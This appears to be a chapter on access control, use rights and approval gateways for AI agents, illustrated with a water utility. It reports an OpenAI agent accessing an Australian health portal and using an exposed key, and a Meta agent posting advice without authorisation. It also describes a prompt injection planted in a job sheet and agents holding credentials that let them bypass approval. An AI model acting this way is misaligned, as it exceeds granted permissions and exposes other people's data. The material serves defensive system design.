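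OpenAI's accounts differ on whether the agent took credentials. On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had read parts of program files and settings, and that a review had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its later statement in IT-Online lists credentials among what the model retrieved. The difference matters because a credential can give access to other systems. Both accounts report no access to individual patients' records.

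According to the same statement, OpenAI's agents also found an exposed access key at the Victorian Department of Health and used it to query a reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. An exposed key makes data reachable, but it doesn't show whether the owner meant to grant a right to view it.

Unauthorised reading is hard to notice because nothing goes missing. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, and the message then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

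In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that fail to report such incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government had not released the full review, so most of the public detail about the agent's actions still comes from OpenAI. Albanese described the direct implications as minor. The portal's data was not especially sensitive, but the same weakness would have been far more serious in a system holding patient records.

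### Labels that follow the data

An *information-flow label* is a tag that travels with data through later processing and limits who may see the results. A simple label has a level, such as public, internal or restricted, and a set of categories, such as "maintenance" or "customers". To see the data, a reader needs at least that level and every category in the set.

When a program combines inputs, the output takes the most restrictive combination of their labels. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976. If input *i* has level *l*<sub>i</sub> and categories *C*<sub>i</sub>, the output's label is

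(max(*l*<sub>1</sub>, …, *l*<sub>n</sub>), *C*<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *C*<sub>n</sub>).

Suppose an AI system summarises the week at the reservoir from published water levels and restricted fault reports:

| Item | Level | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir levels | Public | None |
| Fault reports | Restricted | Maintenance |
| Summary of both | Restricted | Maintenance |
| Summary that also uses customers' complaints (internal) | Restricted | Maintenance, customers |

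A maintenance engineer with restricted clearance can read the first summary, but she can't read the longer one unless she also has clearance for customer data. The people who may read a summary are those who may read all of its sources.

The rule applies even if the summary's only sentence is "The reservoir stood at 3.1 m", because the system records that the model read the fault reports but not whether they affected the sentence. Language models make this problem worse because any word of an answer may depend on any text the model has processed, so a single fault report early in a conversation can restrict every later answer. Zhou and Zhang describe Fides, a system that tracks labels throughout an agent's work and supports selective inspection, which lets the agent keep a restricted result out of the model until the task requires it.

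Information can also leak through what is left out. If the public page hides its forecast whenever a fault report is open, residents can infer the fault from the missing forecast. A stricter test, called *noninterference*, requires that changing the protected inputs not change what an unauthorised viewer observes. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes LLMbda, which has machine-checked proofs of noninterference for conversations and generated code, though the proofs hold only within its formal model.

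Labels protect less well against aggregation. Under the rule, two public inputs combine into a public result, however revealing that result is. The rule sets only a minimum label, so someone still has to raise it for a sensitive inference, such as that the house is empty.

### Bell and LaPadula, and the problem of release

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known model of this kind in the 1970s at MITRE, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Write *L*(*s*) for the current level and categories of a user or program *s*, and *L*(*o*) for the label of an object *o*. One label is ≤ another if its level is no higher and the other contains all its categories. The model has two main rules:

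- *s* may read *o* only if *L*(*o*) ≤ *L*(*s*).
- *s* may write to *o* only if *L*(*s*) ≤ *L*(*o*).

People often shorten these to "no read up, no write down". The rule on writing is less obvious, but without it an AI agent cleared for fault reports could read one and paste it into the public page, and each step would look permitted. The model also has an access matrix like Lampson's, so the right clearance alone is not enough to open a file.

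The two rules protect only secrecy. Unless the matrix forbade it, someone without clearance could alter a restricted report that they could not read. In the 1980s, John McLean objected that a system would count as secure under the model's definition even if it lowered every label to "public" on request and then let everyone read everything, because each access would match the current labels. An institution therefore needs rules about who may change a label, as well as rules about reading and writing.

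A notice that water pressure will be low until 20:00 depends on a restricted fault report, so a utility that forbade all changes to information labels could never warn its customers. To publish the notice, it needs *declassification*, an authorised decision to release restricted information under a looser label. Zhou and Zhang distinguish this from *endorsement*, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. The utility would need endorsement to let a stranger's phone call about a leak change its pumping plan.

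Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands surveyed research on declassification in the 2000s and sorted the policies by what they release, who decides, where in the system release happens and when. For the utility, a usable rule might allow the duty manager to publish a district and an end time through the notice page after an engineer has confirmed the fault. This fixed form leaves little room for other details. If a language model wrote the notice freely from the fault report, it might mention the broken alarm, and the manager would have to catch this. Even with the fixed form, a dozen notices from one district suggest where the network is weakest.

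Organisations have to judge how easy to make release. Labels will soon mean very little if staff can declassify anything with one click, but if permission takes two days, some staff will probably photograph the screen to get around the restriction.

### Assistants that search on a user's behalf

Many AI assistants answer questions by searching an organisation's documents, adding the relevant passages to the model's prompt and writing an answer from them. The natural rule is that the assistant *inherits* the user's permissions and searches only what the user could open. The search system has to apply this filter before any text reaches the model, because removing forbidden sentences from the finished answer could leave others that depend on them.

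Inheritance carries over any mistakes in the existing permissions. A folder that someone shared with the whole company in 2019 may have stayed private in practice because nobody knew where it was, but an assistant can find it in a second. The filter is working correctly in this case, so the utility has to fix the folder's permissions.

Shared accounts cause a different failure. An assistant often builds its search index through a service account that can open everything. If it also answers questions through that account, the maintenance contractor can receive passages from customers' files. Security researchers call such a program a *confused deputy*, because it uses its own broad access on behalf of someone who lacks it. Similarly, if the whole control room shares one login, all six operators gain whatever access any of them needs, and nobody can tell from the log which operator viewed a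 file.

Assistants also store answers to save time. Suppose the analyst asks which districts used the most water, and the system stores the answer under the wording of the question. If the contractor types the same words, he may receive the analyst's answer without a new search. The system should store the label with the answer and check each new reader against the label.

A stored answer can also outlive a permission, as Zhou and Zhang point out. Say an assistant summarises a fault report on Monday, and the utility withdraws the contractor's access to the report on Friday. One solution is to recompute the summary's readers whenever somebody opens it. If *R*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the set of people who may read source *x* at time *t*, the readers of a summary *y* are

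*R*<sub>t</sub>(*y*) = *R*<sub>t</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ … ∩ *R*<sub>t</sub>(*x*<sub>n</sub>).

This approach works only if the system kept a list of the summary's sources. The approach can also lock people out of records of their own decisions, so an auditor may need separate access.

The next step depends on the reason for the withdrawal. If the contractor's job has ended, blocking him is enough, and other readers can keep the summary. If the utility should never have stored the report, it has to find and delete what the assistant derived from it, including search-index entries. If the report was wrong, readers of the summary need a correction more than a deletion. None of these steps affects copies already emailed outside the company.

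### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that tracks where each value an agent handles came from and who may read it. Suppose the operator asks an agent to send today's fault summary to the contractor named on the job sheet. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program to read the job sheet, extract the address, fetch the summary and send it. Another model extracts the address from the job sheet but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and records that the address came from the job sheet and that only maintenance staff may read the summary. Before it sends anything, it checks these labels against a policy.

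An attacker might use prompt injection, hiding an instruction in the job sheet to copy the summary to an outsider. The program has no step for that, so the instruction has no effect. If the attacker changes the address itself, the program will pass the wrong address to the sending step, where the policy on permitted readers has to stop it. Separating the models is therefore not enough without good labels and policies.

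On AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent, the revised paper reports that CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with provable security (the first version reported 67%), compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some tasks, such as "do whatever this email asks", are a poor fit for the design because the agent can't plan them before it reads the data. The guarantee also covers only the flow of data and commands, so a planted sentence could still make a summary wrong.

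Later work mostly extends the idea or tries to make it easier to deploy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that strong guarantees about information flow are difficult to make with the restricted Python in which the system writes its programs, and proposes a simpler language designed for security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers several agents working together, where an instruction planted in one agent's database can travel to another. Zhou and Zhang describe multi-CaMeL, which sends trusted instructions and data from tools between agents through separate channels. They also describe SPIDES, which carries labels from parts of a web page to checks on what a browser agent types and clicks.

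### What a view should show

An authorised viewer can still come away with the wrong idea. Lam and colleagues list misinterpreted outputs among the human risks of digital twins, and link them to poor training, overload and unclear interfaces. A screen that reads only "3.1 m" invites this kind of mistake. The utility could show more:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement or inference | Model estimate |
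| Age of data | Last sensor reading at 16:10; estimate made at 17:40 |
| Uncertainty | 90% interval: 2.8 to 3.4 m |
| Source | Level sensor 2 and the pump's flow meter |

The displayed age should be the time since the reading was taken, not since the screen last refreshed. If a reservoir's level is falling by 0.2 m an hour, a reading from 90 minutes ago is 0.3 m too high. The model may have corrected for this, but its correction depends on assumptions about demand, which is one reason to mark the figure as an estimate.

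The interval usually reflects ordinary variation and may not account for a sensor that has drifted. Naming the source helps here, because an operator who sees 3.1 m on two screens may take one as confirmation of the other when both rely on sensor 2.

Showing everything at once could add to the overload. The label "estimate" and the age of the reading probably belong beside the number, with the rest one click away. Lam and colleagues suggest building information about trust into the data formats of digital-twin platforms, which would prompt developers to consider it from the start.

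The source line can disclose a secret. If a forecast lists a restricted fault report as a source, every viewer learns that there is a fault. The utility could instead write "includes a restricted source" and name somebody who can answer questions, but this still reveals that a restricted report exists. If that fact must stay secret, the utility has to withhold the forecast from viewers who may not know it, or produce another forecast without the report.

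## The right to use a representation as information

The water utility's planning analyst has the right to view how much water each district consumes. She could use the figures to size next year's pumps, tip off a property developer or build up a private archive. Her view right doesn't settle which of these uses is allowed, so a separate use right sets the purpose for which she may rely on the figures, how long she may do so, and whether she may pass them on.

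### Purpose, duration and onward sharing

Suppose a model estimates that the pipe to one house has a 30% chance of leaking this winter. A repair crew could use the estimate to decide where to dig, and an insurer could use it to raise the household's premium. Both would see the same number, so only a rule about what the estimate may be used for can permit the first use and forbid the second.

European law already sets such a limit for personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and bars further processing that is incompatible with them. An organisation judges compatibility partly by how closely the new purpose relates to the original one and how the new use could affect the person concerned. The leak estimate is probably personal data if the utility can link it to a customer.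 A forecast for a whole district usually isn't, so the utility would have to set its own limit on how the forecast is used.

A stated purpose has to exclude some uses. "Choosing which pipes to inspect before March" would cover only the repair crew, while "improving our services" would also cover a marketing campaign and perhaps the sale to the insurer.

The utility needs one expiry date for the permission and another for the representation. The analyst's permission might run until June 2027, but a forecast of tonight's demand is useless by tomorrow morning. An operator who ran the station on yesterday's forecast could be within her permission and still overfill the reservoir.

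When somebody combines sources, the cautious rule is to allow only the purposes that every source allows, as with the readers of a summary. If the utility permits the use of consumption data for planning and leak detection, and of fault reports for maintenance and leak detection, a report that combines them can be used only for leak detection. If the two sources had no purpose in common, nobody could use the report until somebody with authority over both approved a new purpose.

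### A rule in the Open Digital Rights Language

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a way of writing such terms so that software can read them. In W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2*, a policy contains one or more rules, each of which is a permission, a prohibition or a duty. A *constraint* is a logical expression that narrows a rule. W3C's examples include media licences that permit a named person to play a film or a customer to display a photograph in one place.

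The utility could write the analyst's use right like this, with short names in place of full identifiers:

```
{
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "uid": "agreement-17",
  "assigner": "water-utility",
  "assignee": "planning-analyst",
  "conflict": "prohibit",
  "permission": [{
    "target": "district-demand-forecast",
    "action": "use",
    "constraint": [
      { "leftOperand": "purpose",
        "operator": "eq",
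        "rightOperand": "capacity-planning" },
      { "leftOperand": "dateTime",
        "operator": "lteq",
        "rightOperand": "2027-06-30" }
    ]
  }],
  "prohibition": [{
    "target": "district-demand-forecast",
    "action": "distribute"
  }]
}
```

In words, the analyst may use the forecast for capacity planning until 30 June 2027 and may not distribute it.

The policy's type is "Agreement" because a policy of the default type, "Set", grants no privileges to anyone, according to W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2*. ODRL's "use" is a very broad action that includes distribution, so the permission and the prohibition conflict. The "conflict" line makes the prohibition override the permission. Without it, ODRL would treat the whole policy as void.

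ODRL also divides the rights differently from the view, use and execute scheme. Its "use" includes displaying something, so permission to use the forecast also lets the analyst view it. Its "execute" means running a computer program, so the utility would have to define its own action for sending a setting to a pump.

A program that applies these rules needs facts to compare them with. W3C's *Formal Semantics* calls this program an evaluator and requires it to have a formal description of the state of the world, such as which actions people have already performed. The request may also include a purpose. At the utility, the analyst would supply the purpose, which she might choose from a menu as "capacity planning", and the evaluator would have to accept it without checking.

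| Condition | What software can enforce | What rests on contract |
|---|---|---|
| Only the analyst | Her login and the device she uses | She doesn't lend her login to anyone |
| Capacity planning only | A declared purpose, and a tool that offers only planning queries | She doesn't use the answers for anything else |
| Until 30 June 2027 | The system stops answering on that date | She deletes the copies she made earlier |
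| No distribution | The system blocks exports and outgoing email | She doesn't retype or photograph the figures |

A contract still has some force, because it sets out what the analyst may do and gives the utility grounds to act if she breaks it. Logs can also help to enforce it. An analyst who works on district capacity has little reason to request one street's consumption 14 times in an afternoon, and an auditor who saw those requests in the logs could ask her why.

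In *Digital twins as regulated data products*, Digital Isle of Man, a government agency that promotes the island's digital economy, proposes a similar register for the data behind digital twins. Each entry would list permitted and prohibited uses, retention rules and any history of consent. The document is promotional and describes its scenarios as hypothetical, so it offers a format to copy but no evidence that the format changes behaviour.

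### Use without possession of the records

An institution can enforce more of these conditions if the data never leave its computers. The European Health Data Space, which the European Union established by regulation in 2025, applies this idea to health records that researchers, companies and public bodies want to reuse. Most of its rules on reuse apply from March 2029. The process runs roughly as follows:

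1. A researcher applies to a *health data access body*, a public authority, and states the purpose. The regulation permits purposes such as scientific research and public health. It prohibits others, including advertising and decisions that would harm the people in the records.
2. If the authority agrees, it issues a permit that specifies the data, the purpose and the period.
3. The authority makes the records available in a *secure processing environment*, a closed computer system that only the people named in the permit may enter. The records are anonymous or, if the research requires it, carry codes in place of names.
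4. The researcher runs her analysis inside the environment, which logs what she does.
5. She may take out only results that contain no personal data.

The researcher can use the records without possessing them. She may still see individual records while she works, so this is not always use without viewing. But the authority can end her access by closing her account and doesn't have to trust her to delete a file. Checking what leaves the environment also limits onward sharing far better than a promise not to share would.

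Control over purpose remains the weak point, because the environment records which calculations someone runs but not why. Reviewers can compare the results with the permit, and could easily question a study of asthma drugs that produced a list of expensive postcodes. A trained AI model is harder to check before export, because it may have memorised parts of individual records that reviewers would not notice when inspecting it. Once a finding is published in a journal, anyone can use it for any purpose.

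The utility could copy this arrangement for outside consultants, who would run their demand models on its computers and take away district totals. The arrangement would suit an operator much less well, because she needs the forecast at 17:40 and a review that takes a day would be useless to her.

### When a score becomes the decision

A person can use a representation only for permitted purposes and still give it too much weight. For example, a bank might be allowed to use a credit score as one piece of evidence, but refuse everyone whose score is low. The leading European case on this problem concerned SCHUFA, a German credit information agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and supplies these probabilities to lenders.

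A lender refused a loan to a consumer, OQ, on the basis of a SCHUFA score. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, OQ asked for information about the logic behind the score and for the erasure of data. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method but treated the details as a trade secret. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision, a question the CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

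The question depended on Article 22 of the GDPR. In its original wording, Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is contract or consent, the person can also express their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

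SCHUFA had an obvious defence. It had only produced a number, and the bank had decided what to do with it. The court disagreed on the facts that the Wiesbaden court had given it. Verfassungsblog (2023) separates Article 22 into three conditions, and the score met all of them:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and the court read the word broadly enough to include the score.
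- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.
- **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** A poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as the law firm TLT notes in *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*.

According to the law firm Michalsons, the court treats calculating the score as itself an automated individual decision if the third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

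The court's main reason was practical. If the score had counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which had bought the score and didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA, which did know, would have owed no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. Two companies could then have avoided Article 22 by dividing one decision between them.

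The law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the CJEU read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions, and the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid one.

The court did not define "strongly" in its judgment. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, that rate alone doesn't show that the score determines the outcome, because the bank may have found independent reasons, such as unpaid debts, in most of the 97 files. A better test would change only the score and hold the applicant's income, debts and payment history constant. If the outcome nearly always changes too, the score determines it. Banks can rarely show this from their records unless staff recorded an assessment before they saw the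 score.

The test also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on its customers' behaviour. The same score could count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another. A score provider can respond by writing a use condition into its contracts, which might require lenders to weigh other evidence and report how often they depart from the score.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The proposal would keep the three exceptions but present them as conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A lender should therefore check which wording is in force before designing a process around the article.

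### The US test for clinical software

American law draws a similar line for medical software, but it looks at whether a professional can check the reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

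1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, for example a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

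Software that fails any of the four criteria is still legal. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), it counts as a "device", which the FDA regulates, while software that passes all four is exempt.

The fourth criterion comes closest to defining a use right. To help developers meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state in plain language the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, and how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show what is unknown about the particular patient, such as a missing test result. The agency warns against overloading the reader and recommends putting the most relevant information first. Developers may choose another approach if it makes independent review possible.

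The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public FDA briefing from March, compares two versions of a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The version that predicts a patient's future risk can meet the criterion, but the version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours fails it, although it may use the same data.

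Staff at the briefing connected this to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It can lead to errors of commission, where a doctor follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a doctor fails to act because no alert appeared. Showing the software's reasoning helps mainly with errors of commission, because when no alert appears, there is no reasoning to review.

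The FDA issued a revised version of the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with the current one on 29 January. The four statutory criteria did not change, but the agency's interpretation did. It now considers time pressure only under the fourth criterion, not also under the third. The FDA still holds that software giving a specific directive fails the third criterion, but it now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history could qualify. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA's website lists the January 2026 version as final.

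This leniency makes independent review more important. A doctor who sees only one treatment, instead of a ranked list of five, has to think of the alternatives herself.

Under its test, the FDA considers what a product's maker intends and provides, whereas in the SCHUFA judgment the CJEU considered what the lender did with the score. An institution that grants use rights needs to check both, because a program could explain its recommendations perfectly and still have users who accept every one without reading it. At the utility, this would mean checking whether the operator has the information and time to question the 75% pump setting, and whether she ever does.

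### Evidence on relying on advice

Both legal tests assume that people behave differently when a system recommends an action than when it only supplies information. The best-known evidence for this is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as air traffic control and monitoring an industrial process. The researchers divided tasks into stages, from gathering information to carrying out the action, and counted automation as greater if it did more of the work within a stage or covered later stages.

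Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

| Measure | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | −0.34 |
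| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved performance while it worked and worsened it after it failed. The contrast was sharper in the six experiments where added automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action, with τ at 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that choosing an action keeps a person's understanding of the situation up to date, and that people lose this when a machine chooses for them.

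The striking figure of −0.90 rests on little data. At most four of the six experiments could have measured performance after a breakdown, and the researchers looked for this boundary only after seeing the overall results. Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such data can predict performance in reasonably complex systems, which they regard as different in kind from simple ones. They would rather build design principles from research on complex systems.

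If the finding holds, a single use right is too coarse. The forecast that demand will rise this evening helps the operator analyse the situation, while the recommended setting of 75% selects an action for her. A single right lets her use both as information, but the recommendation is more likely to leave her unprepared when the system fails. The utility could let her use the forecast freely and show the recommendation only after she has chosen her own setting.

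A breakdown is also easier to notice than bad advice. In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice on 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. They gave the doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and for half of the doctors they planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the other half. Training evidently did not fully protect the doctors from the errors. However, the planted errors were much more frequent than a hospital would accept from a real system, and no real patient was at risk.

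However, people also make mistakes without advice, and advice can correct them. In another 2025 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients in five written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those who had only conventional resources. An institution that withheld useful advice because its staff might rely on it too much would prevent some errors but leave others uncorrected.

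Simple arithmetic shows when the reply succeeds. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *a* a person's accuracy in those cases, and *c* their accuracy when the advice is wrong. Their overall accuracy with advice is

*A* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Suppose an operator chooses a suitable pump setting 80% of the time without help, 95% of the time with good advice and 50% of the time with bad advice. If the advice is right in 90% of cases, her overall accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 90.5%. At these accuracy rates, advice helps overall as long as it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

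The formula weights all errors equally. Advice that prevents ten cases of wasted electricity but causes one flood would improve the operator's accuracy and still do more harm than good. The reply is therefore strongest for frequent decisions with modest consequences, while *c* matters more than the average for rare and serious ones.

### The advice that exposed data at Meta

In March 2026, a wrong answer from an AI agent led to a security incident at Meta. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an internal AI agent to analyse it. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which draws on reporting by The Information, the agent then posted an answer on the forum without authorisation. Another employee followed the advice, and for about two hours employees without permission could access systems that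 held sensitive company and user data.

Meta confirmed the incident and gave it the company's second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* also reports the company's explanation that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the problem would have been avoided if the engineer who acted on the response had made further checks. The post carried a label identifying it as AI-generated.

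Meta's explanation is only partly right. The agent did execute an action that nobody had approved, since posting to a forum changes something outside the model. But the exposure happened only because a person with the power to change the systems treated the answer as reliable. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, observes that the agent needed no privileged access, only a human who trusted its output.

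Tighter permissions for the agent on the affected systems would therefore not have prevented the exposure. Meta could have stopped it with a check on posting, to keep the answer with the engineer who asked for it, or a check on changes to data access, to catch the mistake whatever its source. The label showed readers where the advice came from, but not whether anybody had tested it or what they could safely use it for.

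### Making a use right more than a label

For the label "for information only" on a recommendation to have any effect, the utility would have to arrange the operator's work so that she can reject the recommendation, and then check whether she does so when she should.

Small details of the screen can affect her decision. If she can accept the 75% setting with one click but has to write an explanation to reject it, she will probably accept it on a busy evening. The utility could ask for a short reason in both cases, or in neither. It also has to accept that she will sometimes reject good advice, because an operator who is reprimanded for every wrong rejection will soon stop rejecting anything.

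Counting how often she agrees with the system is not enough. Suppose the utility tests two operators in a simulator with 200 recommendations, of which 20 are deliberately wrong:

| Operator | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 171 of 180 | 16 of 20 | 93.5% |
| Second | 175 of 180 | 4 of 20 | 89.5% |

The two operators agree with the recommendations at similar rates overall, but the first follows four-fifths of the wrong ones and the second only one-fifth. For the first operator, the recommendation is close to being the decision, and the utility should treat it that way. It could improve the explanation on the screen, give her more time or stop showing her the recommended setting. If none of these changes helps, it should put the same safeguards on the recommendation as it would on an automatic command.

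In everyday work nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong. The utility can instead ask operators to record their own choice before they see the recommendation in a random sample of cases, say one in 20. Comparing these choices with the final settings shows how often the advice changes an operator's mind, and later reservoir readings show whether the change was an improvement. This takes staff time, so it is probably worth doing only for recommendations that could cause serious damage.

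The log of each use should include the version of the representation, the purpose, the person's decision and whether it differed from the recommendation. If the sensor later turns out to have drifted, the utility can find every decision that relied on its readings. It can also warn anyone who received the figure under a right to share it, which is hard if the only record is that 14 people opened the page.

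## Approval between a recommendation and an action

The water utility's AI agent is allowed to propose a new pump speed but not to set it. Many organisations put a message with two buttons, "approve" and "reject", between the proposal and the action. An *approval* is a recorded decision by an authorised principal that permits one proposal. It protects the reservoir only if the agent can't change the pump's speed without it, which the buttons alone don't ensure.

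### From proposal to execution

Suppose that at 17:41 the agent proposes running the pump at 75% for 40 minutes, and the operator hasn't already made the change herself. The process then runs as follows:

1. The agent submits the proposal and stops. The proposal names the target, its current state, the exact change and the reason.
2. The approval system saves the proposal, so that nobody can alter it while it waits, and sends it to someone with authority to decide.
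3. The operator approves, edits or rejects it, and the system records her decision.
4. The gateway in front of the pump's controller checks the record and carries out exactly what she approved, once, before a deadline.

An agent waiting for approval has to pause only the action that needs it. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, the system saves the complete call as a snapshot and notifies the agent that approval is pending, so the agent can work on something else. After approval, the system resumes the call from the snapshot instead of having the language model write it again, which could produce slightly different values.

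The gateway also has to be the only way for the agent's proposals to reach the pump. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) call this *credential confinement*, meaning that only the component that checks approvals holds the credential for the action. They point out that before agents, the person who approved a software change typically also held the login that made it. Now the agent's own process may hold that login while somebody reviews the change on another screen, so the agent can make the change without waiting for approval. Several popular coding tools run commands where the agent can reach the user's credentials.

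The utility's policy table has no rule about approving anything, so it needs two more rows:

| Rule | Principal | Operation | Object | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Operator | Approve | The agent's proposals for pump speed | On shift; at most 80%, for at most 60 minutes |
| 12 | Gateway | Execute | Pump speed | The change matches an unused approval that hasn't expired |

### The record for one pump change

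The finished record might look like this:

```
proposal:        P-2093
proposed by:     pump agent, for the operator on shift
target:          reservoir pump, speed setting
current state:   60%; level estimated at 3.1 m at 17:40
change:          75% for 40 minutes, then back to 60%
reason:          forecast of evening demand, issued 17:30
fingerprint:     6e1f...c9
decision:        approved by operator 07 at 17:46
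screen shown:    layout 8
policy version:  12
valid until:     17:55
times used:      0 of 1
```

The fingerprint is a *cryptographic hash*, a short string that software calculates from the target and the change. In practice, any alteration to either gives a different string. Let *C*(*a*) be an action *a* written in a standard form, and *H* the hash function. At time *t*, the gateway carries out *a* only if

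*H*(*C*(*a*)) = *h*, *t* ≤ *T* and *u* = 0,

where *h* is the fingerprint in the record, *T* the deadline and *u* the number of times anyone has used the approval.

Suppose the operator approves the proposal for 40 minutes, but the agent then sends 75% for 50 minutes. The fingerprints differ, so the gateway must refuse, even though 50 minutes is within the 60-minute limit and the operator could have approved it. The log records the mismatch. To run for 50 minutes, the agent must submit a new proposal for the operator to decide on.

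Another design ignores the agent's version. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a hypothetical employee who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. Once the right person approves, a separate service reads the account, the dashboard and the level of access from the approved record, not from anything the agent sends. At the utility, the pump would then run for the approved 40 minutes, even though the agent sent 50. The log should still record the attempt so that someone can investigate why the agent changed the figure.

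An approval can also become invalid when circumstances change. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), approval to pay an invoice becomes invalid if the company blocks the vendor before the payment goes out. Similarly, the gateway can compare the "current state" line with the reservoir's actual state.

The standard form matters because the same action can be requested in different words. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) puts the fields of a request in a fixed order and drops empty ones, so that trivial differences don't cause a refusal. The utility would also want "40 minutes" and "2,400 seconds" to match. But a standard form that left out the duration would give requests for 40 minutes and 400 minutes the same fingerprint, and the gateway would accept either.

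It is hard to ensure that an approved command runs only once. If the gateway sends the command and gets no reply, the pump may or may not have received it, and a retry could run the pump for a second 40 minutes. Bindschaedler and colleagues attach to each attempt a key calculated from the approval record, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. This works only if the pump's controller checks the key.

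The evidence for these mechanisms is still mostly technical. Fatmi sent a million duplicate requests through 64 concurrent workers, and none executed twice, but this was a vendor's test of its own product on one computer. Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed approval records from 271,035 public traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. That shows the records are feasible, but the researchers didn't compare their design with an approval system in daily use.

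### Separation of duties and the two-person rule

*Separation of duties* divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. In an accounts department, the clerk who enters a supplier's invoice can't also release the payment. Fraud then takes two people, and a colleague can catch an honest mistake before the money is sent.

At the utility, the agent proposes, the operator decides and the gateway executes. Because the agent works on the operator's behalf, its proposal may not be independent of her decision. If she tells it to propose a speed of 75% and then approves the proposal, she has both chosen the action and approved it. This is harmless for an ordinary change of speed, because rule 3 already lets her make one alone. For switching off the overflow alarm, the utility should require an approver who neither asked for the action nor instructs the agent.

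The utility could bar people from holding both the proposing and the approving role (*static* separation), or let them hold both but not use both on the same proposal (*dynamic* separation). A night shift of three people will probably need dynamic separation.

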